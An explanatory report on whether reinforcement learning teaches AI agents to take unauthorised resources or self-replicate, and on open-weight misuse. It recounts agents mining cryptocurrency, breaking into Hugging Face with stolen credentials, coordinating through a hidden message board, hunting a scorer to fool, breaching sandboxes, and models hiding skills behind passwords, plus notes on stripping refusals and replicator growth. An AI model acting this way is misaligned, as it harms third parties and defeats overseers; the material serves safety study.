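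An ordinary checker encourages this. An agent that guesses will sometimes pass, while an agent that stops to ask hasn't finished the task and gets zero. To change that, the developer could reward asking and penalise wrong guesses. Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability p. A right guess earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and asking earns r. Asking is then the better choice when

r > p − (1 − p)c

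With the usual pass/fail reward, r and c are both zero, so guessing is better than asking whenever it has any chance of being right. With r = 0.2 and c = 1, asking is better when the agent has less than a 60% chance of guessing correctly. If r is too high, the agent will learn to ask about everything.

A more natural method is to have a language model play the user and answer questions, so the agent can ask and then finish the task for full reward. A small penalty for each question would discourage needless ones. The developer would have to write both ambiguous tasks and clear ones where asking is unnecessary.

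This could make an agent more likely to ask the user before it rents a machine or starts another copy of itself. It doesn't protect against a user who wants the agent to replicate, because that user will say yes.

### Testing before and after each stage

A developer could measure how much each stage of training improves a model's ability to replicate by running the same replication tests before and after it. Nobody can predict the improvement from a list of the training tasks.

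Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs at each point. The AI Security Institute normally used ten runs per test, which would usually be too few to notice such a rise on a single task. If each run took as long as Palisade's, 200 runs would take 100 to 200 machine-hours, which a company training a large model could afford.

The developer should also compare each result with the starting point, not only with the previous stage. If ten stages each add two percentage points, the total rise is 20 points, but each step might look like noise. But ten separate comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the developer should do more runs before acting on a surprising result.

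If a model's replication scores rise during the infrastructure stage, the infrastructure tasks may not be the cause, since any practice at long tasks might have had the same effect. To find out, the developer could copy the model before that stage, train the copy for the same time on other work, such as ordinary coding, and compare how much each model's scores rise.

Scoring each step separately would make the result more useful. If skills transfer where the tasks overlap, the infrastructure-trained version should improve most at starting a working copy and least at passing identity checks and hiding.

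A test only makes a difference if the developer has decided what to do about a high score. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report, an earlier edition of the work by Liu and colleagues, sorts models into three zones. Green allows routine use with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards, and red means suspending development or use until the risk falls. The report placed most of the models it tested in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. A developer could apply the same rule between training stages, when it can still go back to the earlier weights and change the tasks.

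## Does reinforcement learning lead agents to take resources nobody told them to take?

Limits on what an agent may use matter most if agents tend to take more than their tasks allow. Since late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and a team linked to Alibaba have each reported agents that did this. The Alibaba case happened during reinforcement learning. The other two happened in evaluations, which don't update a model's weights, so if training caused the behaviour, it was earlier training.

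### Why taking more can pay

Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal. An agent built to play chess and one built to design drugs could both benefit from a faster computer. Many AI safety researchers therefore expect very different AI systems to seek the same resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The argument usually concerns a system that has a goal and plans how to reach it.

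Reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour without any such plan. The agent only has to use more than the task provides in some attempts, by chance, and pass more often as a result. Extra time lets an agent check its work, a second machine lets it try two approaches at once, and an internet connection may lead it to a missing file or to the answer. The algorithm then makes everything the agent did in those attempts more likely, including taking the extra resources.

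Suppose an agent takes something extra in 10% of its attempts at a task. Whether the habit grows depends on how often those attempts pass compared with the rest:

| Situation | Success rate with the extra | Success rate without it | Share of passes that include taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power helps with a slow job | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Nobody can do the task without extra access | 30% | 0% | 100% |
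| The agent mines cryptocurrency during a coding task | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The checker fails any attempt that takes extra | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Training encourages going out of bounds when attempts that do so make up more than 10% of the passes, and discourages it when they make up less. Impossible tasks are the worst case because only attempts that went out of bounds are rewarded, however rare they are.

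*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats this more generally with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection. The change depends on the covariance between the trait and success. For a habit that an attempt either shows or doesn't, the covariance is

q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

where q is the share of attempts that show the habit, p₁ is the success rate with it and p₀ is the success rate without it. The paper tested the idea on a toy model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization. A trait that the reward ignored still became more common if it tended to accompany good actions, and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no attempt showed could not spread at all.

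### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-linked team, describes the training of ROME, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3 for programming and command-line work. ROME scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is modest by current standards.

The team first learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times in several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent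 had started the actions responsible.

In one episode, the agent connected from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address in a way that can let an outsider control the machine. The team also found that the agent had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it. The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

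That explanation fits the outside connection better than the mining. An agent without internet access might open a connection to get something it needs, which could raise its chance of passing. If a checker tests whether a program works, mined coins don't help the agent pass unless it can spend them on the task. Mining also ties up chips, and the paper reports that it diverted computing power from training. Without a way to spend the coins on the task, mining at best leaves the success rate unchanged, so reinforcement learning would not systematically encourage it.

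Training could still make the agent slightly more likely to mine by accident if it mined during a few attempts that happened to pass, although such errors should mostly cancel out over time. Alternatively, the agent may have imitated something in its earlier training data, or installed software containing a hidden miner. If the software contained a miner, the logs would still show the agent starting the action.

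The paper's account of the incident doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. It doesn't give the number of episodes, quote any of the agent's reasoning or mention where the coins went. It would be most useful to know whether mining became more common as training went on, and whether attempts that included it passed more often than other attempts at the same tasks. Without that information, the incident is fairly good evidence that an agent did these things unasked, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it to.

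In response, the team built training tasks with security hazards hidden in ordinary work, along with demonstrations of how to finish the work safely.

### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. As proof, the agent retrieves a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

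Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

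Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

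Within hours, the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags without attacking the assigned programs. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that a second scorer would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using a second scorer, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and some of them hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's systems.

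The agents obtained far more access than any ExploitGym task required. They used stolen credentials, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

It isn't clear that the agents wanted access for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. According to the AI, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. But 66 also had a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials that the group could share. Wijk and colleagues had little time to check these classifications. Many agents gathered capabilities that had no clear use yet, in case another agent needed them. This is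 close to what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts, except that the agents were collecting for a group.

No person told the agents to do any of this. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. But other agents did tell some of them to, and 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool.

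### What training contributed

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The agreement also excluded earlier incidents during training and the continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

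They also had only six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves, and had to leave out some details of how OpenAI trained it. They received roughly 1,300 records, which were so long that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that it may have described the agents too charitably, and they can't rule out that it lied.

The evidence about training therefore comes from OpenAI itself. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than intended, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It got hold of the original, copied it exactly, and also earned a reward.

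The first of these tasks was impossible to do as intended, so only an agent that went beyond its limits could pass. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks but can't catch every one in training runs of this size. It also finds it hard to define those limits, since a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut.

OpenAI searched its records and found that out-of-bounds probing and cheating had both become more common over part of one training run behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents shouldn't have had, rose sharply. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. The research agents that set up July's message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were using the earlier one.

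Of the three companies' cases, this is the best evidence that reinforcement learning encouraged agents to take access. OpenAI reported the act, the reward it earned and a rising rate, but it didn't run an experiment to test whether the rewards caused the rise. Models get better at finding openings as they train, which could raise the rate even if the rewards for using them had no effect. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to train a second copy of the model on repaired tasks. The company was also investigating itself. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

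Whatever the research model had learned, its behavior depended heavily on its setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the scaffold and instructions its customers get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

### Anthropic's lone agents

Anthropic's September 2026 review covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Each run involved a single agent. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempts to avoid oversight and no goals beyond the exercise.

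One agent, Claude Mythos 5, did look for money without being told to, but only to get past an obstacle in its task. It was trying to publish a malicious software package and needed an email account to do so. The account required a phone number, which cost money, so the agent tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. It later published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

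Other runs suggest agents may keep going partly because they have no way to stop. An internal research model began attacking unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic reran the model from the moment it discovered the shutdown, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times during its incident, but the command didn't work.

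Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. When Anthropic gave the reminder just before the model's next action, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. It focused on what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it shouldn't continue. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. OpenAI's rates of probing had risen, but the two companies measured different behaviour in different tasks.

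Anthropic tested the cause more directly in one experiment, which ran eight of its ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.8, in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Because the ordinary Opus 4.8 provides a comparison, this is good evidence that rewarding shortcuts can make a model more likely to break into systems in other settings. The 38% is not an estimate for normal training, though, because Anthropic chose the bad environments on purpose and made the attack easy.

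Training can also teach agents to stay within bounds. Anthropic deliberately makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the agent only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these environments out of the training of the released Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, but now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

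In simulated tasks that an agent couldn't finish without crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. Anthropic suspects that removing exploitable training tasks contributed to this improvement, but it hasn't confirmed this.

### Learning what the grader wants

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer that did not exist. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants.

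To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

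| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training, so the late version probably had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

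Reward-seeking was also higher in a model trained to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to reward hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version.

None of these tests involved taking resources, and a reward-seeking model wouldn't take an extra server if it expected the grader to penalise that. But this gives little assurance when nobody grades the agent's work, or when the agent is wrong about what the grader checks, as the ExploitGym agents were.

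In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why training would favour such a habit over tricks that suit each task better. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 groups of attempts. If every group uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind of task can earn rewards in all 1,000 groups, and so can a general strategy. If the developer divides the groups equally among ten kinds of task, each trick can earn rewards in only 100 groups, while the general strategy can still earn them in all 1,000. The general strategy may therefore spread further, even if it helps less on any one task.

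Working out what the checker tests is one such strategy, and looking for extra access may be another. So are reading error messages and checking one's own work, which developers hope varied training will teach. The prediction applies to all of these habits. Taking resources should spread if it raises reward on average across the whole mix of tasks, and tasks that fail an agent for taking too much would lower that average.

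### Has any agent copied itself unasked?

None of these reports describes an agent copying its own weights. The closest case is OpenAI's. After discovering the incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six running workloads that agents had created on its systems. These could outlast a single run, but OpenAI doesn't describe the workloads as copies of a model.

Projects also outlasted the agents working on them. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed the work of hundreds of others. Nobody copied a model to keep the project going.

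Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that might crash their runs, to gather information for the rest. One accepted what another agent called "permadeath". Many volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already failed, so they weren't giving up much. Even so, agents determined to keep running probably wouldn't have volunteered.

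The Price equation suggests why ordinary training might produce agents that take access but don't copy themselves. An agent can find a stray password in many environments, and using it sometimes helps. The agent's own weights usually sit on the developer's servers, which the machine running its commands can't reach, so q for copying them is close to zero. Copying them would also take time and seldom help with the task. When several agents would do a job better than one, OpenAI's models can already launch helpers through an official tool, without copying any weights.

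This could change if developers train agents on tasks that involve managing AI models. An agent that can read its own weights and finish sooner by starting another copy would have both the opportunity to copy itself and a reward for doing so. Developers could check for such environments before training begins.

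## Could a malicious actor train an open-weight model to replicate?

A developer can keep such environments out of its own training, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware and skill can train it further on whatever they like. A well-funded team could probably train an open-weight model to complete the simplified replication tasks researchers have tested, because several such models already complete them often enough for training to work. It is much less clear that the trained model would keep running for long outside a laboratory, or that many people capable of building it would want to.

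### What it would take

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can make small changes to a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Training a large model to replicate would probably take at least a professional team.

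| Requirement | How scarce it is |
|---|---|
| A capable base model | Not scarce, since anyone can download one |
| Removing its refusals | Not scarce, since the methods are cheap and well known |
| Computing power | Expensive for the largest models, but available to rent |
| Environments | General command-line tasks are public, but realistic defenders and customers are hard to build |
| Skill | Fairly scarce, though AI tools increasingly help |
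| Motive | Scarce among people who have everything else |

The scarcity matters less once somebody has done the work. Tse and colleagues point out that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. A model trained to replicate could be published and downloaded in the same way.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained versions of the model for misuse and did not publish them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

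The researchers used reinforcement learning throughout. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it in two risk areas: biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and cybersecurity, with 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

In biology the model improved substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. In cybersecurity the training made almost no difference. The model still scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model succeeded on five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's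 "High" capability level in either area.

Nobody trained the model to replicate. OpenAI also left out self-improvement, the third risk area it tracks, because it thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the necessary agent skills much.

The cybersecurity result is the closest to replication, and the reasons for failure are more informative than the scores. Most of these reasons had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. Extra practice didn't fix this, which didn't surprise Wallace and colleagues because gpt-oss already had a lot of training as a general agent.

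That result would be good news for defenders, but it may not hold for other models or larger training sets. Yang and colleagues later achieved large gains on command-line tasks with a far larger training set. Wallace and colleagues list their small training set and simple scaffold as reasons they might have fallen short of the true maximum. Their "worst case" reflects only what one company achieved in 2025, in the areas it chose.

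METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered the six most urgent at least partly addressed. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not share the thresholds that define "High", so outsiders could not check how close the model had come to reaching them.

METR also notes that its review did not cover actors with larger budgets than OpenAI had assumed, including those with no bad intentions. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. For replication, the equivalent would be a company that trains an open-weight model to excel at cloud engineering and publishes the weights, which would do much of the work a malicious actor would otherwise have to do.

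*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines in 2026, reports less extensive testing than OpenAI's earlier work. The company fine-tuned its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. The altered models gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. But this is a milder test than training a model to get better at the dangerous task, which OpenAI had also tried. Apollo Research separately tested Inkling for scheming and sabotage, which are closer to loss of control. Those tests mainly measure what a model tends to do, which matters less when a malicious actor supplies the intention.

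### How far open models trail closed ones

At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. The four-month estimate came from an index of general benchmarks, and the eight-month estimate came from METR's time-horizon tasks. The institute suggests that the estimates may differ because open models struggle more with long agent tasks. If so, the eight-month estimate is the better guide to replication.

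The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

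Those comparisons used closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute warned that the gap it had measured didn't predict how soon open models would match those jumps.

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that July, was an early test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so the difference in steps can't be converted into a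 lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

None of these figures measures replication, and the institute says that its cybersecurity results don't carry over to other capabilities. For planning, a policymaker could reasonably assume that an open-weight model will match today's closed models at replication in about half a year, give or take several months.

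Safeguards would add very little to that delay. The institute found in 2025 that basic techniques cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and that anyone who has the weights can switch off any separate monitoring model. In its 2026 tests, the testers hardly needed such techniques. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

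### Train a model or wait for a better one?

An actor who can wait may not need to train anything. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus went from rarely producing a working copy to usually producing one after nine months of general progress. If open models follow about half a year behind, their users will get a similar improvement without any training of their own. A training project is worthwhile only if it finishes well before the next good open-weight release, and building realistic environments takes time. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back were also general ones that each new model tends to reduce.

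But the strongest open models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even if stored compactly at half a byte per parameter, about 12 times as much as the largest package Palisade's agents copied. Few computers could run it, which would limit where it could replicate. A much smaller model trained to replicate might spread more easily despite being less capable overall.

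Research on persuasion, an unrelated skill, gives some support for this. The AI Security Institute found that small open models trained specifically to persuade people could rival much larger ones, and that such training mattered more than size. But replication requires a long series of actions rather than a short conversation. Ivison and colleagues' command-line training, which is a closer match, helped a small model much more than a larger one, but the small model still failed most of the benchmark afterwards.

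A malicious actor therefore has the least reason to train a model for servers with data-centre chips, which can run a large general model, and the most reason to train one for cheap household devices. Even on those devices, the advantage from training might not last long if ordinary small models catch up with GLM-5.2 as soon as Zhou and Freeman expect.

Training could still matter by making copies more reliable. A population of replicators grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it:

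successors per copy = attempts before removal × success rate

Suppose a copy makes five attempts to replicate before it is removed. At a 15% success rate, it leaves 0.75 successors on average, and after ten generations the population has fallen to about 6% of its starting size. At 30%, it leaves 1.5, and the population grows about 58-fold over the same ten generations. An improvement that looks modest on a benchmark could therefore determine whether the copies die out or spread.

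Somebody could also spread an agent without copying model weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that agents such as those built with the OpenClaw framework are defined by text files of roughly 50 kilobytes, which are easy to copy. It considers it plausible that somebody will have a working project to spread such agents within a year. These agents would need no special training, but they depend on a model run by another company, which could cut off their access.

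### Who would want an uncontrolled replicator?

For almost any criminal who wants money, a botnet is more useful than an uncontrolled replicator. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, and it already lets criminals use other people's computers. The operator can rent it out, update it, point it at a target or keep it inactive while the police are looking. The creator of an uncontrolled replicator can't make it do any of these things. Nothing makes the replicator send money to its creator, it may attract investigators at a bad moment, and it has to carry gigabytes of weights, while ordinary malware is tiny.

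Cybersecurity experts interviewed by Live Science drew a similar conclusion. One of them, Watkins, worried less about AI systems roaming the internet than about human attackers using AI.

A replicator might still appeal to botnet operators because, as Zhou and Freeman note, it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices and would have no central point for defenders to shut off. Even if an operator intended to stay in charge, a mistake in the program or the operator's arrest could leave the copies running with nobody directing them. In a similar accident in 1988, the Morris worm disrupted a sizeable part of the early internet because it copied itself far more aggressively than its author had planned.

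Some people might want a replicator that nobody controls, for example to cause damage, to seek attention, or because they believe AI systems should be free. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. A government might value an attack that is hard to trace, but it would risk the copies ending up in its own networks.

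As building a replicator gets easier, the rarity of people who want to build one gives less protection. Suppose each capable team has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year. With 100 such teams, the chance that at least one tries is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 teams, it is 63%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but adding teams also raises the overall chance at other rates. Better tools and smaller models increase the number of capable teams even if nobody's intentions change.

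### What could stop it?

Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as effective as adding safeguards after training at making a model resist learning that material later. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

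Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing replication. Thinking Machines suggests that it might work for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular findings in particular documents. But a model that replicates mostly needs to know how to install software and run servers, which many manuals explain and which is a large part of what customers pay for. A developer could filter out material on breaking into computers, though this would make the model less useful to defenders. Tse and colleagues also warn that a model can use information it finds while working, even if that information was missing from its training data. The Toronto worm did this with published security advisories.

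Another approach is to make the weights resist tampering, so that removing a safeguard costs almost as much as training a new model. In a review of this research, Tse and colleagues report that leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and that some tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. Even with a method that worked, the developer would have to decide what to block, and blocking server administration would make the model much less useful.

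Developers can also fine-tune a model for the dangerous task before deciding whether to publish its weights, as OpenAI did. This test would be fairly simple to extend to replication, since the evaluations already exist. Its result would have to hold for years, because nobody can recall published weights and later scaffolds may make the model more capable. The Singapore Consensus says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

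Another weakness is that OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by showing that existing open-weight models were about as capable. A series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if no single release looked important, so Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers would test what a well-resourced actor with the weights could get the model to do. The risks it identifies don't include loss of control, though the red lines it adopts from a companion framework do. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control a greater risk than closed release does. That finding is hard to accept for replication, because an agent running on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights and the developer can't switch it off.

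Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time, which may be the most a developer can offer. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

After a model's weights are published, responsibility moves to the companies that host models and rent out computers. A cloud provider that checks its customers could notice an unknown group renting hundreds of chips to train a model, and later make it harder for the copies to rent machines. These checks are less useful against a project training a small model, because its computing needs look like those of an ordinary start-up. They don't affect copies on hijacked machines, because those copies don't rent from a provider. Hosting platforms can remove a harmful model, but Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use often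 disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

Device security works no matter who trained the model, and it also stops ordinary malware. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the likely hosts as poorly secured household devices. Saxton notes that Anthropic's test left a maintenance connection open. A password on that connection would have blocked the route the agent used.

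Owners seldom secure every device, but securing some of them may be enough to stop the copies from multiplying. In the earlier example, a copy with a 30% success rate left an average of 1.5 successors. If half of the devices it tried were secure against it, the average would fall to 0.75 and the population would shrink, unless the copies could make up the difference by trying more devices before anyone removed them. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on household devices to take days to double in number, which would give defenders some time to find them.

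## Should developers train on dangerous-capability tests or keep them out of training?

OpenAI trained private copies of gpt-oss-120b for misuse, then published the model without that training. People who argue over whether developers should "train on dangerous tasks" often mean something quite different. A developer with a set of replication tests can use it in at least four ways:

- train the model it releases on the tasks, so that the model gets better at them
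- train a separate copy on the tasks, to find out how good the model could become, and never release the copy
- train the released model to refuse such tasks
- exclude the tasks from training, perhaps along with everything that resembles them

A developer can train some weights on dangerous-capability tests and keep the tests out of training for others, because it can treat the weights it releases differently from the weights it keeps. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two approaches.

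There seems to be little reason to train the released model on the replication tests. Ordinary infrastructure tasks already teach the skills customers want, and a shop that uses a model to run its servers doesn't need one that has practised getting past identity checks. Training on the tests as well would add only a little practice, and the tests would no longer reliably measure whether the model can replicate.

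### Training a copy to see what it can do

The case for training a copy of the model is that prompting often fails to bring out everything it can do, sometimes because the evaluator hasn't tried hard enough. Anthropic (2026) concedes in the history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of greatly underestimating its models' abilities was low.

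METR's *Autonomy evals guide* (2024) deals with this problem by sorting failures. The evaluator makes a reasonable effort with prompts and scaffolds, then reads the runs to see why the agent failed. Some failures are "spurious", meaning that modest further work on the model or its tools would remove them. A likely example is an agent that plans a server installation correctly but keeps typing commands in the wrong format. The evaluator fixes these failures, by fine-tuning if necessary, and measures again. METR warns that treating real failures as spurious will make the result too high.

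A model might also hold back deliberately, in which case better prompts may not help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examined whether training could bring out skills that a model hides. The researchers trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when a password appeared at both ends of the question, and a weak model's answers otherwise. They put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples so that the models wouldn't respond to just any odd sentence.

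Without the password, users saw only a weak model. But fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden skill completely. It could also recover skills that the demonstrations didn't cover, including some locked with other passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

So few examples are very unlikely to have taught the skill from scratch, which makes this good evidence that fine-tuning can uncover abilities that prompting misses. It is weaker evidence about a model that underperforms because it has inferred what a test is for. In these experiments, researchers had trained the models to underperform, and a model that does so for its own reasons might respond differently to fine-tuning.

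Reinforcement learning can recover a skill only if the model sometimes tries to use it. Suppose a model would pass a replication task 60% of the time if it tried, but it tries in only one run in twenty. It then passes 3% of runs, and about 39% of groups of sixteen runs contain a success. Every success comes from a run in which the model tried, so rewarding success makes trying more common. If the model never tries, there are no successes to reward, and the developer needs demonstrations.

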